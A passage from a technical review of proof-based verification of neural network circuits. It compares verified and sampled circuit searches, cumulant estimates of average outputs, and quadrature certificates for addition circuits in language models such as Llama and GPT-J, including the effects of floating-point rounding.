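A standard verifier checks one network at a time, so the model and a copy of the circuit are joined into a single network. Both halves receive the same input, and activity outside the circuit is held constant in the copy. The verifier then uses bound propagation to calculate an upper limit on the difference between the two outputs.

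A second version handles the choice of replacement. The circuit receives one of the chosen images, while the full model receives any image z from the region. The activity that z produces outside the circuit then replaces the corresponding activity in the copy. The proof therefore covers every replacement that an image in the region could produce, rather than a single average or a few samples.

The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the smaller circuit still passes the test. Hadad and colleagues ran the search with a sampled test and with the verified test on four small vision networks. Three recognise objects in photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway (TaxiNet). The components are neurons for MNIST and image filters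 for the others. The table gives average sizes and times for about 100 circuits per network.

| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Size, verified | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
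| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the verified circuits hold over the region by construction. Surprisingly, they need at most about three extra components on average, but the verified search is roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times slower.

The second test varies the replacement, and 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held over the region. The verified circuits were about the same size as the others, but some were too large to simplify the network much. On CIFAR-10, the verified circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average, which is nearly the whole network.

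### What counts as a smallest circuit

Researchers want small circuits, but removing components one at a time may not find the smallest. In a proof, Hadad and colleagues use the example of a network that adds three components, ReLU(x), −ReLU(x) and x. For inputs between 0 and 1, it outputs x. Replacing any one component with zero makes the output wrong for some inputs, so the search stops with all three. But removing both ReLUs at once leaves x, which is the correct output.

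They distinguish four levels of minimality:

| Level | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components |

A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of tests that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Repeatedly trying to remove each component until none can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the network's size.

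The simple search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The example violates this condition, because x works alone but adding −ReLU(x) makes the output zero. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the test varies both the input and the replacement, the replacements cover at least the same region as the inputs, and the replacements include every mixture of activity from different images. The last requirement is demanding because activity in one layer determines activity in the next, so no single image could usually produce a mixture of activity from two images.

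The search for the smallest circuit uses blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. When the condition above holds, every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. No working circuit can then be smaller than the smallest selection of components that includes a member of every known blocking set. In tests on MNIST, some circuits from the simple search were exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would work.

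A model can have more than one smallest circuit. In the example above, ReLU(x) alone also gives the right output between 0 and 1, so two circuits with one component each work. If the inputs also include negative numbers, only x works. So proving that a circuit matches the model over a region does not show that the model uses only that circuit.

The same ambiguity affects circuits found by sampling. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs and compared the circuits in different versions. The circuits seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

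### Estimating an average without sampling

One can also calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs or proving a worst-case bound. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for one particular MLP with random weights, averaging over normally distributed inputs.

Their method describes the activity at each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how the activity departs from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The calculation has four steps:

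1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each round of weighted sums, combine the cumulants using the weights. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each round of neuron functions, approximate the new cumulants with a series, and drop those above a chosen order K.
4. At the output, read off the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

For a single ReLU neuron whose input is normal with average 0 and standard deviation σ, the average output is exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. In later layers the inputs are no longer exactly normal, and the higher orders correct for this.

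Wu and colleagues prove that, for polynomial neuron functions and a fixed number of layers, the method can reach a given small error with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. They tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of computation. With four layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

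The advantage over sampling is largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeds a high threshold, and compared their estimates with those from 5,695 random samples, which took a similar amount of computation. Their error was below 30 per cent even for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which that many samples would usually miss. They hope to use such estimates in training to make models avoid rare but catastrophic behaviour that might never appear in a sample.

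The theorem describes the error averaged over random weights, so it does not certify the estimate for any one network. Trained networks remain an open problem. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary sampling, perhaps because its weights stopped being random. They suggest separating trained weights into a structured part and a random part, and think finding the structure may require information about the training.

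The integration errors in the modulo 59 addition network are several times smaller than random phases would typically give. Assuming random phases would therefore overestimate this layer's error. But training could just as easily produce errors that reinforce one another, and the estimate would then be too low.

### The case for sampling

Sampling works on networks that the other methods cannot handle. Mueller and colleagues scored circuits in a model with 8 billion parameters, whereas the largest network in the verified searches had 72 candidate components. Sampling also doesn't require a formula for the task or the inputs. Wu and colleagues' proposed method needs a precise description of the input distribution. Such a description might exist for board games or formal mathematics, but ordinary text is available only as a collection of examples.

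A proof can also cover the wrong inputs. The proofs for the image circuits cover small changes to the pixels of three images, but a photograph of the same traffic sign from another angle is far outside that region. For language models, almost all the numerical inputs in a continuous region around a prompt correspond to no text. A circuit could fail on some of these inputs and still match the model on every real sentence. A large sample of real prompts may be better evidence of how well a circuit describes the model in ordinary use than a proof about inputs that never occur.

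Sampling is a poor choice when failures are rare and serious, or when someone is looking for them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that failures occur less than once in a million inputs, a tester needs about three million random inputs without failure. Even that result would not protect against an attacker, who can search for failing inputs instead of drawing inputs at random.

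## Where the method fails on realistic models

The addition network modulo 59 suits a quadrature certificate unusually well. It computes a known formula, and its neurons are arranged around a circle. The curve they sample has a slope of at most 2, and each neuron's weights mostly follow one wave. The network has only one MLP layer and 3,481 inputs. Language models are less suitable in all these respects, though some of the problems can be fixed. The fairest test is a language model that adds numbers, because some of these models also represent numbers on circles.

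### Addition inside language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with between 6 and 8 billion parameters, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. All three models represent a number by its position along a line and on several circles, mainly with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share one position.

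In GPT-J, attention copies the positions of a and b to the last token of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the position of a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only 1 per cent of the neurons and held the rest at their averages, the model still completed 80 per cent of the prompts correctly. Replacing the inputs of the kept neurons with fitted sums of waves preserved about three quarters of the performance. But they do not know exactly how the layers form a + b. They suspect the layers use the clock's multiplication identities, though they could not isolate them, and they cite quadrature as another possible method.

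In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that the model uses for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, for example, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Setting these 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Setting the roughly 14,000 other neurons in that layer's MLP to zero left accuracy at 86 per cent.

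The 28 neurons form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster computes the sum's position on a circle with that cluster's period, and the clusters write their outputs in perpendicular directions. For 6 + 8, the position is 0 on the circle with period 2 and 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10.

Suppose the model scores each candidate answer by the cosine of its angle from the sum, with equal weight on every circle. The table shows how much each circle lowers the score of the next whole number.

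| Period | Angle between neighbouring numbers | Score lost by the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 2.000 |
| 5 | 72° | 0.691 |
| 10 | 36° | 0.191 |
| 20 | 18° | 0.049 |
| 50 | 7.2° | 0.008 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 0.002 |

The total margin is 2.94, and two thirds of it comes from the smallest circle. This fits an experiment by Feucht and colleagues, who removed the two neurons with period 2 and found that probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

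The same calculation gives a margin of exactly zero between 14 and 114, because all six periods divide 100 and the two numbers have the same position on every circle. When the researchers moved the internal sum from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. A certificate based on the circles alone could not separate the two answers. The position along the line might separate them, but nobody seems to have bounded its contribution.

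The causal evidence also has a gap, because the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to change the model's answer by moving the sum around them. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, calls the resulting account "compelling, but incomplete".

### A formula to compare with

Addition is one of the few tasks in a language model with a known formula, but the formula may describe a layer better than the whole model. Llama answered only 82 per cent of the questions about months correctly with offsets of up to one year. On some prompts Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", layer 18 had still computed the right sum. A certificate for that layer could therefore hold even though the model's final answer was wrong.

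The pizza formula does not carry over unchanged. With period 2, an odd number and an even number are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| is zero. The formula therefore gives every candidate the same score for half of all sums. This problem did not arise in the network modulo 59 because 59 is odd.

Nobody has a formula for most of what language models do, such as choosing the next word of a story. One workaround is to compare the model with a smaller network, as in the verified circuits described earlier. Another is to certify a single property, such as an upper limit on an output. Yip and colleagues suggest that parts of their derivation could help even without an exact integral. They propose separating the input directions that determine the output from those that don't, and reordering the neurons along the directions that do.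 They also propose approximating each layer by the first few terms of its Fourier series.

### Gated layers and the number of dimensions

Llama's MLP layers are gated, a design known as SwiGLU. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the input x and multiplies them after applying SiLU to one:

SiLU(gᵢ · x) · (uᵢ · x).

The vectors gᵢ and uᵢ are the neuron's gate weights and up weights. Such a neuron can have separate phases for a and b in each of the two sums, and another phase in its output weights. In the network modulo 59, the doubled phase reduced two numbers per neuron to one, but nobody has reported a similar reduction for Llama.

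Without one, the neurons have to cover several dimensions. On a circle, 116 evenly spaced neurons are about 3° apart. In a grid covering every combination of two phases, the same 116 neurons are about 33° apart, and with three phases they are about 74° apart. Keeping the 3° spacing would take 13,456 neurons for two phases, nearly all the neurons in the layer, and 1.6 million for three.

Integrals over space have the same problem. The interval method of Hsiang and colleagues needs Qᵈ points in d dimensions, where Q is the number along each side, and the resources needed for their version of CROWN grow roughly as Q²ᵈ. Certifying one two-dimensional network with 2,048 points per side took 148 gigabytes of memory. The same spacing in three dimensions would need 2,048 times as many points.

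However, a gated layer may not need an integral to add. Take six neurons with phases φ of 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300°. Let the gate receive cos(ka + φ), let the up weights give cos(kb + φ), and let the output weight for candidate c be cos(kc + 2φ). The sum follows in three steps:

1. Pair each neuron with the one 180° away. Both of its weighted sums change sign, while its output weight stays the same.
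2. Use the identity SiLU(g) − SiLU(−g) = g. Each pair then contributes exactly cos(ka + φ) · cos(kb + φ) · cos(kc + 2φ).
3. Expand this product into four waves and add the three pairs. Three of the waves cancel, leaving ¾ · cos k(a + b − c).

This is the clock's score, without the pizza method's weak pairs or any integration error. Llama's 28 neurons average fewer than five per period, which is too few for a useful slope bound but close to the number that multiplication requires. But the neurons do not follow this design exactly. Feucht and colleagues found that, on questions about dates and times, about 17 of the 28 read one number through the gate weights and the other through the up weights. For ordinary addition, every neuron read both numbers through both sets of weights.

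GPT-J has no gates, so it is a better place to look for quadrature. Its 4,587 most important neurons average about 170 per layer, or 42 for each of the four main periods. If those 42 neurons were spread evenly around a circle, they would give a slope bound of about 0.47 for the absolute-value curve, which is not vacuous. The formulas that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted already include phases for a and b, but no published work seems to have checked whether these two phases agree, whether the output phase is their sum, or how evenly the neurons are spaced.

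### Slopes that depend on the rest of the model

SiLU has no kink and its slope never exceeds 1.1, but a gated neuron multiplies the SiLU of one sum by another sum, so its slope has no fixed limit. If both sums stay between −1 and 1, the slope is at most about 1.2. If they range from −10 to 10, it can reach 14. Large gate weights also make a neuron switch on over a narrow range of inputs, which causes the same problem as the steep ramps described earlier.

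Language models commonly control the size of their internal values with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root-mean-square size of its entries before each layer. This makes the slopes finite, but it also makes every input to a neuron depend on the rest of the vector. If a ReLU layer has no biases, dividing its input by a positive number simply divides its output by the same number. With a SiLU neuron, rescaling the input also changes the shape of the curve that the neuron samples.

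Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, reports that the scale can vary more than 250-fold between tokens and layers. The output of the six-neuron adder above would keep its shape, but its size would vary by a factor of 250², or 62,500, because the adder multiplies two scaled values. Sah also proves that no single gated layer without biases can make the same yes-or-no decision at every scale, because its output shrinks at least as fast as the square of the scale. A certificate for such a layer must therefore state the range of scales it covers.

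Attention can be even steeper. Suppose a token with value x attends to two others, with values 10 and −10, in proportion to e¹⁰ˣ and e⁻¹⁰ˣ. The output is 10 · tanh(10x), which has a slope of 100 at x = 0. Changing x from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by almost 1. If the two values were 20 and −20, with proportions e²⁰ˣ and e⁻²⁰ˣ, the slope at x = 0 would be 400.

Fixing the attention at one half removed this problem in the network modulo 59. In a language model, we can take the MLP layer's input as given and certify only what the model computes from it. To cover attention too, a proof would have to bound the effect of the heads, the separate parts of an attention layer that each move information. In GPT-J, 20 of the 448 heads reproduced 84 per cent of the effect that all the heads together have on addition. This makes the task smaller, but a proof would still have to bound the effect of the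 other 428.

### Leftovers and shared neurons

The leftover terms were the hardest part of the addition network to bound. In Llama, they include the roughly 14,000 other neurons in the layer, which Feucht and colleagues did not describe. Suppose each of these neurons could change a score by 0.001. If the signs of these changes were unrelated, the total would typically be about 0.12. Without any information about the signs, however, a proof would have to allow for a total of 14, several times the margin of 2.94 calculated above.

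Some of these neurons also contribute to the sum. The drop from 95 to 86 per cent came mostly from problems with two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues think their selection probably missed neurons with long periods. Adding those neurons to the explanation would leave less unexplained, but a certificate would still need a bound on the rest.

Neurons that serve several unrelated purposes make a layer harder to certify. A neuron might respond both to numbers ending in 5 and to some feature of the surrounding text. Its response to the text then enters the same weighted sum as the wave for the number, and SiLU and the multiplication mix the two. Restricting the certificate to plain arithmetic prompts helps, since the other features may hardly vary across those prompts. The addition neurons also respond in similar patterns to all four kinds of question, so sharing neurons between those tasks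 does little harm.

The structure can also change with further training. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, a method that adds a small adjustment to the weights, made the circles in layer 18 closer to perfect. Any certificate would have to be recomputed after such a change. But the result also suggests that training could shrink the leftovers, one of the remedies Gross and colleagues proposed.

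### Errors that grow with depth

Even small errors can become large when they pass through many layers. If a layer has a Lipschitz constant L, an error of size ε in its input can become an error of Lε in its output. The next layer can multiply that by L again. If each of n layers also adds a new error of ε, the bound on the total is

ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

The table shows this bound when each layer adds an error of 0.01. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks, each with attention and an MLP.

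| Lipschitz constant of each layer | 1 layer | 8 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 8,600 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 33 | 9 × 10¹² |

The true error is usually much smaller than the bound obtained by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, because consecutive layers don't always stretch the same directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 3 and divides its second by 3, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the inputs unchanged, so the pair's Lipschitz constant is 1, but multiplying the separate constants gives 9. For four such pairs, the product is 6,561, although the true constant is still 1.

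Methods that track correlations between layers reduce this loss but do not remove it. The bounds of Hsiang and colleagues still loosen exponentially with depth, so they certified their eight-layer weather model for only one fixed input, where errors grow more slowly. For the same reason, they did not certify how input changes affect repeated predictions of a chaotic system.

Average error seems to be less of a problem. For random networks, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their estimates grows at most as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is now the number of layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant. When K is 2, doubling the depth would then multiply the squared error by at most 4. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not give a worst-case bound for a trained model.

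### Deciding which inputs to cover

The natural test set for addition up to 99 has 10,000 prompts, all in the same format. A computer can try every one, so a certificate is useful only if it covers more than these. Trying every possible prompt is infeasible. IBM's Granite 4.2 model, for example, has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, which gives about 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts.

One option is to define the set inside the model. For layer 18 of Llama, it could contain every input vector that places a and b at the right points on the circles, with leftovers below a stated size. A proof about this set would not show how often real prompts produce vectors inside it, but a program could measure the leftovers each time the model runs and flag any input to which the certificate does not apply. This approach would still require useful bounds on the layer itself, which nobody has yet proved.

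### A quadrature rule built on purpose

All these difficulties concern circuits learned in training. Sah instead designs a quadrature rule and adds it to the gated layers of two pretrained models, Granite 4.2 (3 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 (4 billion). The rule is part of a circuit that adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers.

The circuit has to undo normalization. It carries each value x together with a reference r, and normalization multiplies both by the same unknown factor. Their ratio does not change, so the circuit needs to compute x/r using only gated neurons. It relies on the identity

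(12/π²) · ∫ SiLU(−eˢr) · (−eˢx) ds = x/r,

where s runs over all real numbers. Each neuron samples this curve at one value of s, and neighbouring neurons are 0.55 apart. Multiplying r and x by a common factor only shifts the curve along the s-axis. Evenly spaced nodes give almost the same total wherever the curve lies, as long as they extend far enough on both sides.

Because the curve is smooth, Sah can prove that replacing the integral with a sum causes an error of less than 0.0000063 times the value, with at most 39 neurons. With twice the spacing, the same formula gives a bound of nearly 2 per cent. The design meets the conditions that trained layers fail: the formula is known, one variable orders the neurons, they are evenly spaced, and the added weights have no unexplained remainder.

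On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, the circuit produced the right digits 99.17 per cent of the time in Granite and every time in Qwen. The original Granite model had answered about 16 per cent correctly, and the original Qwen model about 47 per cent.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

The errors in Granite come from rounding. When the circuit multiplies, it adds the digit products in each column and calculates the carry. A total of 79 carries 7 and a total of 80 carries 8, so the circuit switches at 79.5. The computed total must therefore be within 0.5 of the true total.

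This would be easy in exact arithmetic, but language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 64 and 128, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so 79.3 rounds to 79.5. The table gives the proved error bounds for a total of 81.

| Source of error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Quadrature, in exact arithmetic | 0.0005 |
| All sources, in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) | 0.15 |
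| All sources, in BF16 with the sums kept in FP32 | 1.43 |

In FP32 the error bound is 0.15, which is below 0.5, so the carry is guaranteed to be right. Most of the 0.15 comes from a small adjustment that Sah makes to the weights to suit BF16. In BF16, the guarantee fails for totals above 28. At a total of 81, the bound is about 2,800 times the quadrature error. In practice, about 1 per cent of carries in Granite came out wrong, and running only the added circuit in FP32 corrected them.

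The result also depends on the order of operations. In Sah's FP32 example, a computer starts with 16,777,216, adds 1 a hundred times, and then subtracts 16,777,216. The answer should be 100, but the computer returns 0. The next number that FP32 can represent is 16,777,218, so each addition of 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. A different order would have given the right answer, and different hardware or software may use different orders.

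A proof over the real numbers describes an ideal program, and the deployed program can behave differently because it rounds. For the network modulo 59, the difference can be negligible. A standard bound on the rounding error from adding 116 terms in FP32 is about 0.00002, far below the quadrature bounds. If the program rounded every partial sum to BF16, the same formula would give a bound of about 2, which is more than the largest value of the integral. A proof can account for this by including rounding and stating the number format and order of operations it assumes. Hsiang and colleagues leave this step to future work.

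### The cost in labour

Yip and colleagues call their approach "highly labour intensive" and say that it needs automated tools to be of practical use. Training one of their networks took only about 12 minutes on a single graphics processor, and all the experiments together took less than 1,000 processor hours. The slow part was the mathematics, which involved noticing the doubled phases, finding the integral, and working out why the scores looked like the clock's. Even after this work, several terms in that one-layer network have no bound.

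AI systems could do this work. They have become much better at mathematics since Yip and colleagues wrote in 2024, and a program can search for phases, fit formulas and check bounds across many layers. I expect labour to be the easiest of these obstacles to remove, but automation cannot help where a layer has no simple formula.

Another reply is that only a small critical part of the model may need a certificate. The circuit that Sah added partly supports this. It has less than 0.06 per cent as many active weights as the model, and because those weights are separate, a proof about the circuit need not account for neurons that serve other purposes.

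The rest of the model still has to use the circuit's result correctly. An early version of the circuit wrote each digit as a separate token, a format that was rare in Granite's training data. The model then failed 19 of 60 school mathematics problems, all of which it had solved before, even though the circuit's arithmetic was right in 18 of the 19. Writing numbers in the usual format fixed most of these failures. Even then, for 5284 + −57, the circuit correctly produced 5227, but the model then appended two digits copied from the question, giving 522784. An external calculator program got every answer right in the same tests, so for arithmetic at least, using a calculator is a simpler way to get a reliable result.
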